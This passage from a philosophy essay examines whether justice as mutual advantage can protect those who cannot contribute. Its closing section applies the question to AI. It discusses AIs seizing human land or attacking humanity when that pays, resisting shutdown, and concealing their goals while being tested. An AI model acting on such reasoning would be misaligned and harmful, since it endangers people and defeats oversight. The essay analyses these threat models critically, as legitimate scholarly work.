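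Eriksson thinks it is usually rather easy in reality to recognise people with permanent and severe disabilities. Even where it isn't, contributors have an incentive to find out. Rawls's parties also share because they lack information, but Rawls withholds it from them for moral reasons. The contributors in Vanderschraaf's game just happen not to know, so a better medical test could end D's protection even if everyone stayed as rational and healthy as before.

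### Vanderschraaf's claim that they can share

Vanderschraaf's best reply is that he claimed only that self-interested people *can* sustain a rule that protects the vulnerable, not that they must. On this reading, mutual advantage means that contributors do better than they would without rules, as they do here (0.707 rather than 0.6), even if another rule would give them more.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the idea of mutual advantage rules out helping D. It also shows how self-interested people could sustain aid. Once everyone shares with D, A can't gain by deciding on her own to stop, because the others will treat her as guilty. A practice could survive this way for generations even if every contributor would prefer a different one.

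Eriksson replies that people who want only their own advantage have no reason to choose the rule that gives them less. To explain their choice, Vanderschraaf would have to give them another motive, such as altruism, or show that helping D benefits them. Punishment doesn't solve the problem, since they would also need a reason to set up a system that punishes people for neglecting D.

Her point about punishment is an instance of the folk theorem in game theory, which Van Schoelandt mentions in connection with Vanderschraaf's work. Roughly, if a game is likely enough to continue, suitable punishments can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on her. Suppose the rule required A and all other providers to burn a tenth of every good before dividing the rest, and treated anyone who refused as guilty. A would get √0.45, or about 0.67 a round, which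 is still more than 0.6. Self-interested people in her position could therefore sustain the burning, though nobody would take this as evidence that they had a reason to start it.

Feeding D is better than burning food, but A's payoffs are the same either way. If contributors can discuss their rules, they can agree to stop doing either. They would all gain, and D could not resist the change. The sharing rule is therefore stable against one person acting alone but not against contributors acting together, unless they want to keep it for some reason besides their own gain.

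### Equal concern in every situation

Jeppe von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, argues that even a successful possibility proof doesn't address the vulnerability objection. The game shows that justice as mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations. But the objection, according to von Platz, is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, in all relevant situations.

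Suppose, in the hard case, that a new medicine reduces the time A is inactive from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Without sharing, she would now get 0.9, compared with 0.707 under the sharing rule, so the rule no longer benefits her. D still needs as much food as before, but A, now healthier, has lost her reason to provide it. On von Platz's view, D's claim to concern should not depend on A's health.

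Vanderschraaf could answer that impartial theories demand "equal basic concern", and that he never promised to derive such a theory from self-interest. That would be a fair reply, because a critic can't refute mutual advantage merely by defining justice as its rival does. But von Platz can show that the proof is insufficient with a weaker premise. Eriksson (2024) writes in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* that many people find it deeply unjust for severely disabled people to depend on the changing goodwill of others. People can share this intuition without accepting a whole theory of impartial justice, and it applies to the game, where D depends on a convention that contributors have no selfish reason to prefer.

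### Contributing if you can

Eriksson charges that Vanderschraaf has abandoned mutual advantage because he replaces the contribution requirement with a weaker rule that people must contribute if they can. She thinks this is a moral assumption, since self-interested contributors would keep the stronger requirement. She points out that Vanderschraaf makes the same charge against Gauthier, because Gauthier's baseline already includes property rights, which should be part of what the agreement produces.

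Whether the charge is fair depends on how Vanderschraaf uses the weaker requirement. If he only wants to show that mutual advantage is compatible with helping D, he can drop the stronger requirement without replacing it with anything moral. But Eriksson notes that Vanderschraaf also uses *reflective equilibrium*, a method of adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit together. If he prefers the rule that includes D because it fits people's judgements about justice, he is using those judgements to select the rule, and self-interest only helps to keep it in force.

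Without the contribution requirement, the theory also has trouble limiting who receives its benefits. In his 2011 article, Vanderschraaf concluded that justice as mutual advantage might have to extend its benefits to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures, and that its real problem was the threat of being too inclusive. The game allows this because it requires nothing of inactive recipients. A society could punish providers for neglecting cattle, for neglecting disabled people, or for neither. Many of these rules would leave contributors better off than having no rules, so the contributors' gains do not determine which beings the rules should protect.

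Sugden proposed explaining D's inclusion by humanity instead. In *Reply to critics* (2021), Vanderschraaf considers how Hume's laws of humanity might become part of his own account of justice. Including them could give contributors a reason to choose the rule that feeds D, but that reason would be their concern for D, and the game would explain only how they keep one another to the rule.

Eriksson finds the theory more promising as an explanation of why people share, which Vanderschraaf said in 2021 was his main aim. She suggests that in the distant past, keeping track of who would never recover may have taken more effort than it saved. People could have evolved a general tendency to help anyone in need because it was usually to their mutual advantage, even though it sometimes benefited people who could never repay them. This might well explain why A feels that she ought to feed D. But if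 A can now tell D apart from people who will recover, learning that the feeling evolved because her ancestors could not easily do so gives her no selfish reason to keep feeding D.

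## Whether protecting the weak requires a non-instrumental premise

A might feed D because she wants insurance, hopes to look trustworthy, loves D or can't tell whether D will recover. In each case her reason goes when the fear, hope, affection or ignorance behind it goes. This happens with so many different proposals that the trouble probably doesn't come from a flaw in any one of them. A short argument explains it:

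1. Instrumental reason supports a constraint for a person only if accepting the constraint serves ends she has.
2. Including some beings under the rules of justice serves no end of some powerful people.
3. So instrumental reason gives those people no reason to include those beings.
4. Justice requires those people to include them.
5. So justice needs a further premise, which instrumental reason does not supply.

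The first step covers dispositions and rules as well as single acts, so it allows for Gauthier's point that being trustworthy can benefit a person even when a particular honest act does not. The second step requires only that one person, typical or not, is strong, secure and indifferent to D.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because justice may not give everyone a reason to act. In 1972 the British philosopher Philippa Foot compared moral rules to rules of etiquette, which apply to people who don't care about them without giving those people a reason to comply. On a view like hers, A would act unjustly by letting D starve but might have no reason not to. The further premise would then only have to explain why D counts. If justice does give people reasons, as Gauthier and Scanlon both thought, the premise must also give A a reason. A mutual-advantage theorist can't adopt Foot's view, because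 on the mutual-advantage theory rules are just only if each party has reason to accept them.

### Ends that already include D

If A wants D to live, feeding D serves one of her ends, so the second step of the argument is false of her. Most people have some wish of this kind. But the standing D gets from other people's concern lasts only as long as that concern, and the argument requires only one powerful person who lacks it.

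A better reply is that people who care about the weak can give the others a reason to help protect them. Suppose 95 of a town's 100 producers want D fed. They vote for a tax of 0.2 units on each producer, which raises the 20 units D needs, and a fine of 5 units for anyone who evades it. The other five producers care nothing for D, but paying is in their interest if the chance of being caught evading is above one in 25. Nobody in the town is then both powerful and indifferent enough for D's inclusion to serve none of their ends.

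This is roughly how welfare states deal with unwilling taxpayers, and it works. But the five's reason to pay is to avoid a fine, and they would have the same reason if the majority were taxing them to build a statue. Also, if most of the 95 lose interest in D, they can repeal the tax, and they would have no instrumental reason to keep it. According to the fourth step, repealing it would be unjust.

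Uncertainty about one's own future has similar limits. Eriksson argued that self-interested people lose their reason to share with the permanently vulnerable once they can identify who those people are. Some uncertainty will always remain, since no test can tell A for certain that a stroke won't leave her helpless at sixty. She will therefore always have some reason to support care for people who become helpless, and this protects a great many people. But she already knows that she was not born unable to work, so she can support a rule that covers strokes and leaves out disabilities present from birth.

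### Trusting the theory instead

Gauthier would have rejected the claim that justice requires D's inclusion. In a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, he recommended "trusting theory rather than intuition" and ignoring intellectual fashions. He could therefore argue that if justice consists of the constraints that rational people would accept, and some rational people have no reason to accept a constraint that protects D, then justice does not require them to accept one.

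This has some merit, because people have had confident intuitions in favour of slavery and against lending money at interest. A theorist who always gave way to intuition could never correct such mistakes.

Gauthier dismissed readers' intuitions on the condition that morality fits within the domain of rational choice. A reader who is surer that letting D starve is unjust than that this condition holds can reasonably reject the condition. Gauthier's later work gives her some support, since his 1986 theory relied on a maximising conception of rationality that he later called mistaken. He didn't change his mind because of D, but the change suggests that the theory was never secure enough to overrule a widely shared judgement about a starving person.

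There is a more modest way to reject the fourth step. Van Schoelandt mentions theorists who would demand guarantees of justice only in the circumstances of justice, and who think justice is neither possible nor required outside them. Whether this excludes D depends on what those circumstances are. A and D both need food, there isn't enough to satisfy everyone, and each would like the same 20 units. If scarcity and conflicting aims are sufficient, D is in the circumstances of justice. Only a further requirement of roughly equal power would exclude D, but whether weakness can deprive someone of a claim of justice is the question in dispute.

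### Gewirth: what every agent must claim

The first step is close to a definition of instrumental reason, so there is little point in denying it. Kantian philosophers deny an assumption that often accompanies it, that a rational person as such has only instrumental reasons. They try to show that anybody who acts at all is already committed to respecting others, whatever she wants. If they are right, the further premise is still not instrumental, but A can't reject it without contradicting herself.

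The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave the best-known argument of this type in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline:

- A acts for a purpose, such as bringing in a harvest, and so regards the purpose as good.
- She can't pursue this or any other purpose without some freedom and well-being, so she must regard those as necessary goods.
- She must therefore hold that she has a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to take them away.
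- Her ground for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
- Everyone else who has purposes can claim the right on the same ground, so she must grant it to them too.

Gewirth concluded that people must act in accord with the basic rights of those they affect as well as their own. He thought these rights include help with basic needs when the helper would lose nothing comparable. He also held that beings who only partly have the abilities of an agent have these rights in proportion to those abilities. D, who can't produce food but may have many purposes, would do much better under this principle than in Gauthier's bargain.

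The usual objection is to the move from needing something to having a right to it. A needs her freedom and wants B not to interfere with it. But she can want this without thinking that B has any reason to oblige her, as a chess player wants her opponent to overlook a threat without believing that he ought to. If all A must say is "I need my freedom", then consistency only requires her to admit that B needs freedom too, and she can admit this without doing anything about it.

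Gewirth replied that if A does not claim the right, she has to accept that other people may take her freedom away, and she can't accept this because she needs her freedom for every purpose she has. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), answered that she need not lay down any rule for others, whether it forbids interference or permits it. She can simply try to stop them from interfering. This answer seems right, because Gewirth's argument works on someone who already thinks of herself as making claims that others should recognise, and the amoral person he wanted to convince doesn't have to think of herself that way.

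### Korsgaard: valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from self-consciousness. A hungry person, unlike a hungry dog, can ask whether her hunger is a reason to eat. Korsgaard thought people answer such questions by relying on *practical identities*, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, farmer or friend. On this view, a farmer has a reason to get up at five in the morning because she values herself as a farmer.

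A person can give up almost any particular identity, but not the need for some identity, because without one she would have no reasons to act on. She has this need because she is human, a creature who has to reflect before acting. So, Korsgaard argued, if she values anything at all, she must value her own humanity.

To extend the argument to other people, Korsgaard borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be understood by only one person. She thought that reasons, like meanings, are public. If B calls A's name, A hears a word and not just a noise, and she has to stop or decide to walk on, so B has already affected her deliberations. Korsgaard concluded that A can't treat her own humanity as a source of reasons without treating B's as one too.

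Critics most often object to this last stage. A can understand that B's hunger gives B a reason to look for food without sharing that reason, just as she can understand why her opponent in chess moves his bishop. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, shows that other people must be able to understand A's reasons, but not that they must act on them. An egoist can sincerely say that everybody has reason to value their own humanity without sharing other people's reasons.

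In 2006 David Enoch raised a broader objection to any attempt to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. Even if respecting others is part of being an agent, someone can ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", Enoch's word for a creature who does nearly everything agents do but lacks that commitment. Defenders reply that only agents ask for reasons, so nobody can ask the question from outside agency. But being unable to opt out of agency does not by itself give anyone a reason to meet its standards, just as being unable to leave a game does not by itself give a player a reason to win it.

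Korsgaard's approach has an advantage over most contract theories, because it would give D a claim even if D could never reason about principles. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argued that animals too have claims on us, because things can be good or bad for them, and the same is true of D. But this helps D only if A accepts the move from her own good to other creatures' good.

### Southwood: people who reason well together

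Nicholas Southwood, who raised the normativity objection against Gauthier, also criticised Hobbesian theories for failing to explain why morality makes the same demands on rich and poor, or strong and weak. His own theory, in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), grounds morality in the common code that people would agree to live by if they were perfectly *deliberatively* rational. Such people reason well, both alone and together. They are consistent, listen to others, and respond to what others say. The standard concerns how they deliberate, so it does not specify what they should want or measure how well they get it.

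This middle position is attractive. It explains why bargaining power should not count, because a threat changes what B will put up with but gives B nothing to think about. It also requires less than Scanlon's view, since the parties need not start with a desire to justify themselves.

The difficulty is deciding how much good deliberation requires. If A only has to be consistent and understand what B tells her, she can listen carefully to B's case for an equal division and then insist on 60 units. If she has to give weight to B's concerns because they are B's, she can't insist on 60, but the standard then already contains much of equal respect for persons, and someone who doubts equal respect will doubt the standard too. Southwood, like Scanlon, would also need to explain how the code protects a D who can't take part in deliberation.

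None of these three arguments has persuaded most philosophers that an amoral person contradicts herself. They fail at much the same step, the one from A's concern with her own agency to a concern with someone else's. That is some evidence that the step can't be made, though not proof, and people still defend all three arguments.

### Impartiality as a condition of bargaining

Another possibility is that rational bargaining is already impartial, so no one has to add impartiality from outside. Contractarians have good reason to hope so, because they otherwise face a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If they use prior moral norms to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement adds, but if they put no constraints on the starting point, the outcome may not be a moral one at all.

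The assumption of *symmetry* is supposed to help. A bargaining rule is symmetric if swapping the parties' names does not change the result, so that parties in identical positions get identical gains. In the example, A and B can each gain up to 40 units, and neither can gain anything without the other. Symmetry and a ban on waste together give them 20 units each, which brings them to the familiar 60 and 40. Only symmetry excludes a rule that gives A 30 units of the surplus and B 10, since that rule would also avoid waste and leave both better off.

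In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1959), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the notion of "rational expectations" can't support symmetry. He was opposing the view that symmetry follows from equal rationality, on which A has no reason to settle for less than B gets if she is as rational as B and their positions are the same. To make his case, he asked how anyone would identify an irrational expectation.

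A simple game shows why this question is hard. A and B each write down how much of the surplus they want. If the two demands add up to 40 or less, each gets what they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the older partner in their valley has always taken 30, and A is older. A expects B to write 10, B expects A to write 30, and both are right. Neither can do better by writing a different number, and neither seems irrational. An equal split would be just as stable if both expected it.

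Thrasher argued against contractarians in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that rationality does not imply. Contractarians want symmetry because it picks out a single division; without it, a great many unequal divisions are as rational as the equal one. But if they have to add it as a separate assumption, they have not derived justice from a rational bargain.

Thoma replied in 2015 with a new derivation of symmetry, which she argued needs no moral assumption if one understands the contractarian's question correctly. Her case depends partly on how much of the bargaining procedure the theorist specifies. In many economic models, the rules settle who makes the first offer or how costly delay is to each side, and such rules can favour one party. Gauthier's text arguably lets the parties decide how to bargain. Without a fixed procedure, neither party has a procedural advantage to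 exploit, so it is more plausible that parties with the same possible gains would end up with the same gains. On this reading, the theorist added the custom of the valley to the problem. Thrasher's side could answer that real people always bargain with some history behind them, and that the choice to abstract from it needs its own defence.

Thoma may well be right about A and B, but that would make little difference to D. Symmetry requires equal treatment of people in the same bargaining position, and D is not in the same position as A or B. For example, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, which is fully symmetric, gives each person the average of what she adds to the group over all the orders in which people could join it. A adds 40 units if she joins before B and 80 if she joins after, so she gets 60. B adds 20 or 60, so she gets 40. D adds nothing in any order, so she gets nothing.

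Symmetry would help D only if it held between persons as such, whatever they can contribute or threaten. Rawls's parties are symmetrical in this way because the veil hides what they can do. But equal rationality can't justify that kind of symmetry, since A does not become less rational when she notices that she can work and D can't. Gauthier argues that people won't reliably keep a coerced bargain. This may protect B, since treating B unfairly might well wreck the harvest, but it doesn't protect D, who can't work.

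### Moehler's division of labour

Instrumental reason may be able to justify part of morality even if it can't justify all of it. Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) assigns different tasks to different kinds of reason. Moehler (2019) describes the theory as meant for deeply divided societies whose members may include liberals, people who reject liberal morality and people with no moral commitments.

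The first level is traditional morality. Where members of a society agree on its moral rules, they live by those rules and value the ideals behind them at least partly for their own sake. Van Schoelandt (2019), in *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities*, gives Rawls's theory as an example. The second level applies only when moral argument, arbitration and every other peaceful method have failed and violence is likely. Moehler then appeals to prudence, assuming that the people concerned want lasting peace more than they want to win any single dispute. Van Schoelandt thinks two levels are a simplification and would prefer a continuum.

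The second level has one rule, Moehler's *weak principle of universalization*. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, explain how it modifies an ordinary bargain. Suppose A and B dispute 30 units of grain. If they fight, they will destroy 10 units, leaving A with 18 and B with 2. An ordinary bargain starts from these amounts, which reflect their strength, and evenly splits the 10 units they save by not fighting, so A gets 23 and B gets 7. If B needs 10 units to live, Moehler's principle first raises B's starting point to 10. Only 2 units are then left to split, so A gets 19 and B gets 11.

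Moehler gives two reasons why A would agree to this. A person left with too little to live on has an incentive to turn to violence, which threatens the peace. And since people are roughly equal by nature, nobody can be sure of being the stronger party in every future dispute, so A may want the minimum herself one day.

Messina and Wiens doubt that prudence selects Moehler's principle. They consider fixed divisions that ignore bargaining power, such as always giving one party three eighths. In the grain dispute, any fixed division that gives A more than 18 units and B more than 2 will hold once each expects the other to stick to it, because both would do worse by fighting. Infinitely many divisions meet this condition, including one that gives A 25 and B 5 and leaves B short of food. They conclude that Moehler must either add a requirement that isn't part of the standard conception of instrumental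 rationality or give up the claim that his principle is uniquely rational.

In his reply, *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice*, Moehler (2023) said that critics had misunderstood the aim of contractarianism, and that contractarians including Gauthier had encouraged the misunderstanding. The aim, he said, was always to derive morality from the theory of rational choice together with assumptions about human nature, the conditions of cooperation and people's basic interests, which narrow down the choice, rather than from that theory alone. Some of these assumptions are normative, but that doesn't make them moral, since the principle that contradictory statements can't both be true is also normative and nobody considers it moral.

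This is a good answer to the complaint that he uses more than instrumental rationality. It also shows that his additions concern ends that people have, above all an overriding interest in peace, so the second level binds only those who have that interest. Messina and Wiens note that the theory does not cover people who would rather fight than compromise on their moral principles.

D falls outside the second level for a different reason. Neither of Moehler's arguments for the minimum gives A much reason to extend it to someone who can never fight. D will not turn to violence, however hungry, and A can take all of D's grain without risking the peace. Moehler favours an unconditional basic income, which D would receive, but he would still have to show why prudent people wouldn't restrict the payment to those who might otherwise cause trouble.

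In practice, then, D has to rely on the first level. Under the theory, people who share an ideal that covers D should live by it, and this may be all the protection D needs. This division of labour is sensible and fits the five-step argument, because the part of morality that protects D doesn't rest on prudence. But on Moehler's account the first level has authority only as long as people agree with it. If A stops sharing the ideal and B is ready to fight A over D's food, the second level will protect D only through B's strength.

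### Non-instrumental, optional or false

If steps 1, 2 and 4 are true and justice does give people reasons, the argument shows that the premise protecting D is not instrumental. It does not support the separate claims that the premise is false or that reason requires no one to accept it.

To show that reason does not require the premise, one would have to add that practical reason is *only* instrumental. The first step covers what instrumental reason supports and leaves open whether there are other kinds of practical reason. If Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments fail, that would be evidence against some other kinds, but it would come from examining their arguments, not from the case of D.

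It is also hard to treat instrumental reason as the only kind that needs no defence. Suppose A wants a harvest and knows she must plant to get one, but can't be bothered. Most people would call this irrational, but the reason can't be that taking the means to her ends serves some further end of hers, because she could fail to take the means to that end too. Hampton and Korsgaard both argued in the 1990s that anyone who accepts the instrumental standard thereby accepts a standard whose authority doesn't come from her desires. Moehler himself counts the rationality of agents among his normative assumptions. This doesn't show that D's claim is a second such standard, but it does mean that a sceptic can't dismiss the claim merely because its authority would have to come from something other than A's desires.

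Even if it would not be irrational for A to ignore D, she might still have a reason not to. Someone who has never cared for music isn't irrational if she sees no point in going to a concert, but she may be missing something worth hearing. Scanlon's view that people can have reasons without the matching desires allows for this. So an impartial theorist can admit, as Barry did, that no argument will force A to care, without admitting that she has no reason to.

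Whether the premise is false is another question. Suppose A's grandfather stole what is now her best field from B's family. A gains nothing by accepting this and may lose the field, but that has no bearing on whether he stole it. Similarly, D may have a claim even if A gains nothing by recognising it. Showing that D has no claim takes a different sort of argument, such as J. L. Mackie's in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values and that they would be very strange things if they existed. His argument applies to claims made on behalf of the strong as much as the weak.

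Defenders of impartiality can make the opposite mistake of inferring that a premise about D's standing is true because justice needs it. Their conclusion is only as secure as the judgement that excluding D is unjust. If the further premise is only that D has a claim to be included, it practically repeats that judgement and gives Gauthier no new reason to accept it. Scanlon's critics similarly complained that his contract repeats moral judgements made before it.

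## What an instrumentally rational AI would have reason to accept

The argument that protecting D requires a non-instrumental premise works if even one person is powerful, secure and indifferent to D. Few people fit that description completely. Everyone has been a helpless child, nobody can rule out a stroke, and most people love somebody who might one day be in D's position. An artificial intelligence (AI) need not have any of these ties to the weak.

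### Intelligence without the motive

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended what he called the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom meant roughly instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

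The thesis concerns what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom added that an AI that values only calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. He wrote this before companies began training AI models on enormous amounts of human writing, and it may be less true of those models.

The possibility matters for a theory of justice even if it is remote. The pi calculator could study Scanlon, predict which principles people would reject, and correctly explain why D's objection to starving outweighs A's objection to losing 10 units. It would still have no instrumental reason to feed D unless doing so helped it calculate more decimals.

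An AI that is indifferent to people could still harm them. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate pi, for example, could use farmers' land for computers.

Kantians such as Gewirth and Korsgaard might deny the thesis, because they think anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to respecting others. If Gewirth is right, the pi calculator contradicts itself by ignoring D's rights. Some moral realists would also deny the thesis. They hold that there are objective moral facts and that nobody can fully grasp them without being moved to act on them. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to want D fed.

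Bostrom's definition of intelligence largely avoids the Kantian denial. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be excellent at planning. An AI that contradicts itself in Gewirth's sense might likewise deserve to be called irrational and still calculate just as many decimals.

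Bostrom replies to the realist that an AI might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully, or might have some other desire strong enough to override them. The second reply seems better, because people often do what they sincerely believe is wrong when they want something else more. It is hard to be sure that an AI would lack the faculty, since one that had to predict and persuade human beings would need to understand their moral ideas very well. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would also support the thesis, although Bostrom does not rely on it.

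The pi calculator may still have a reason to feed D. If Scanlon is right about reasons, it has one but fails to respond to it, so it still doesn't feed D.

### Reasons to cooperate with humans

An AI that cared only about calculating pi would still have reasons to respect some human beings, the same two Hobbes relied on. It might gain from cooperating with people and might have something to fear from them. People own the computers, run the power stations and can switch machines off. While that remains true, the AI may well calculate more decimals by keeping its agreements than by breaking them, so it has the same kind of reason to deal fairly with B as A has.

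Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons. If an AI cooperates only because this produces the most decimals, he writes, its behaviour will change instantly once it expects to produce more by destroying humanity. The change resembles A's demand for new terms after she acquired her plough, except that A still wanted B's help. If AIs could do without human help and had nothing to fear from human resistance, all humans would be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

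Even before then, the AI would not have reason to accept protections for everyone. It has no more use for D than A has. B could refuse to supply electricity unless the AI left D alone, much as Bob bargained on his dog's behalf. But D's safety would then depend on B's affection for D and on the AI's need for B's electricity.

Bostrom points out that an AI might change its own final goals so that it valued keeping its commitments as an end in itself, and let others verify the change. Such an AI would be transparent, whereas people are only translucent, so Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization would apply better to it than to them.

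This works only if others can verify the change. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites experiments suggesting that AI models may conceal their goals and appear to share human aims only while someone is testing them. An AI that committed itself in order to win trust would also have no reason to extend the commitment to D, whose trust it doesn't need.

### Contracts and property for AIs

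Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that the law should give AIs reasons of mutual advantage to leave humans alone. Their proposal concerns AIs that can make long-term plans and do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Under present law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's goals would overlap by 80 per cent, the company would want to shut it down or reprogram it. Because the AI could foresee this, it would have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to act first.

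Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with the following payoffs. To attack means to try to destroy the other side or disempower it permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Threatening to punish the AI would add little, since it already expects people to shut it down. People also could not convincingly promise never to switch it off, because they might change their minds as AIs became more capable.

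Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a bargain that small. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than either could get from a successful attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

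The evidence offered for the idea concerns trade and peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people with similar abilities, and the worry is that AIs' abilities may not stay close to ours.

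The model is also fragile because it leaves out *discounting*, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges cooperation needs to win. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so trade is never worth as much as a successful attack. A 0.1 per cent chance in each round that trade will end for good has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic and expect trade to make both sides steadily richer, so larger gains could restore their result.

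Fear could also defeat the proposal. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains an equilibrium after the law has changed. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so peace depends on trust. Suppose both sides must decide once, at the start. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, the AI has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that humans won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it only has to be about 17 per cent sure. The rights therefore promote peace much more effectively when both sides expect large gains from trade.

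### Gains from trade and the value of the land

Salib and Goldstein accept that all this depends on people having something to sell. If humans had nothing to offer, they write, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize human resources. AIs could buy resources from people only until they had bought everything they wanted, so in the longer run the proposal relies on human labour.

People might remain better than AIs at some tasks. Even if they did not, Salib and Goldstein argue, they could have a *comparative advantage* at some tasks, meaning that they give up less than an AI does by performing them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 1,000 units of research or 100 safety inspections, while a woman can do either 1 unit of research or 1 inspection. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each inspection it does, while she gives up only 1. If the AI pays her the value of 5 units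 of research for each inspection, both gain.

This guarantees that she does better than she would without trade, but it doesn't guarantee her a living. The AI will never pay more for an inspection than the value of the hundredth of an hour it would need to do the inspection itself. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $1,000, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If computers become so plentiful that an hour is worth $2, she can earn at most 2 cents an hour. Salib and Goldstein expect AI labour to become so valuable that AIs will hand over lesser tasks to people. That could happen, but only if AI time stays scarce as well as productive, and companies have a strong incentive to build more computers.

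A person who owned land could perhaps grow her own food instead of buying it. But an argument from comparative advantage depends on people keeping what they own, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not respect their property.

Imagine a village whose fields yield 40 units a year to the people who farm them. An AI could get 100 units a year by covering the fields with computers and solar panels. It could leave the farms alone and pay the villagers 10 units a year for odd jobs, for a net gain of 30 units a year. It could rent the land from them for 60 units a year. Or it could seize the land, losing 200 units in the fight.

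| What the AI does | AI's gain over ten years | Villagers' yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Hires the villagers | 300 | 50 |
| Rents the land | 400 | 60 |
| Seizes the land | 800 | 0 |

Hiring and renting both leave each side better off than no dealings at all, and both sides prefer renting. But seizing the land gives the AI twice as much as renting it, and the AI is ahead by the end of the fourth year. A more patient AI is worse for the villagers, because the land keeps yielding 100 units a year to whoever holds it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, by contrast, a successful attack brings a fixed 5,000, while trade keeps producing gains. They could answer that the 5,000 includes everything the captured resources will ever yield. But then trading with people has to be worth more than everything people own, which someone worried about expropriation doubts.

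Over the ten years, the villagers would be safe if the AI would lose more than 600 units in a fight. Their ability to resist would then be protecting them, because the gains from trade alone would not be enough.

Law could also deter an AI from robbing a village. An AI that owned property would want courts to protect it, and the robbery might put its own holdings at risk. This would be a good reason for restraint as long as AIs needed the same courts as people. But if AIs could enforce contracts among themselves, they would do better with a rule that protected every AI's property but not the villagers' property, just as the contributors in Vanderschraaf's game do better with a rule that leaves out D.

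Salib and Goldstein use a historical example to show why trading partners need legal protection. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portugal because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The confiscations continued even though the merchants were useful to the country and seizing their assets damaged its trade. The example also shows that being worth trading with may not be enough to secure legal protection.

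Salib and Goldstein list several ways catastrophic conflict could still arise under their proposal. The proposal is most promising while AIs are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need people. It would do nothing directly for D, who has no labour or land to sell.

### Norms that designers choose

Engineers can try to shape an AI's goals. Bostrom thought that deliberate effort might produce an AI that valued human welfare or moral goodness, and some researchers want to use contract theory to decide what such an AI should be like. Making AIs act on human values is usually called *alignment*.

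Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They object to the common practice of treating human values as preferences, adding up many people's preferences, and training an AI to satisfy the total. They argue, among other things, that the standard theory of rational choice gives no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align each AI with norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on those norms. They think this approach respects people as individuals better than adding up preferences does, and would let many AIs serve different ends while promoting mutual benefit and limiting harm.

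Respect for each individual can conflict with mutual benefit, as when A and B would gain by leaving D out. What D gets from this proposal depends on which of the two prevails, whether D counts as a relevant stakeholder, and who speaks for D if D can't negotiate.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, build more directly on mutual benefit. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than with the best alternative outside it. They call this contractualism, but their definition is closer to Gauthier's view than to Scanlon's. In a footnote, they mention reasonable rejection as another possible aim and say that much of their account would still hold if they adopted it.

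They measure mutual benefit by a formula from the mathematician John Nash. One takes each affected agent's gain over a baseline without cooperation and multiplies the gains together:

mutual benefit = (gain of agent 1) × (gain of agent 2) × … × (gain of agent *N*)

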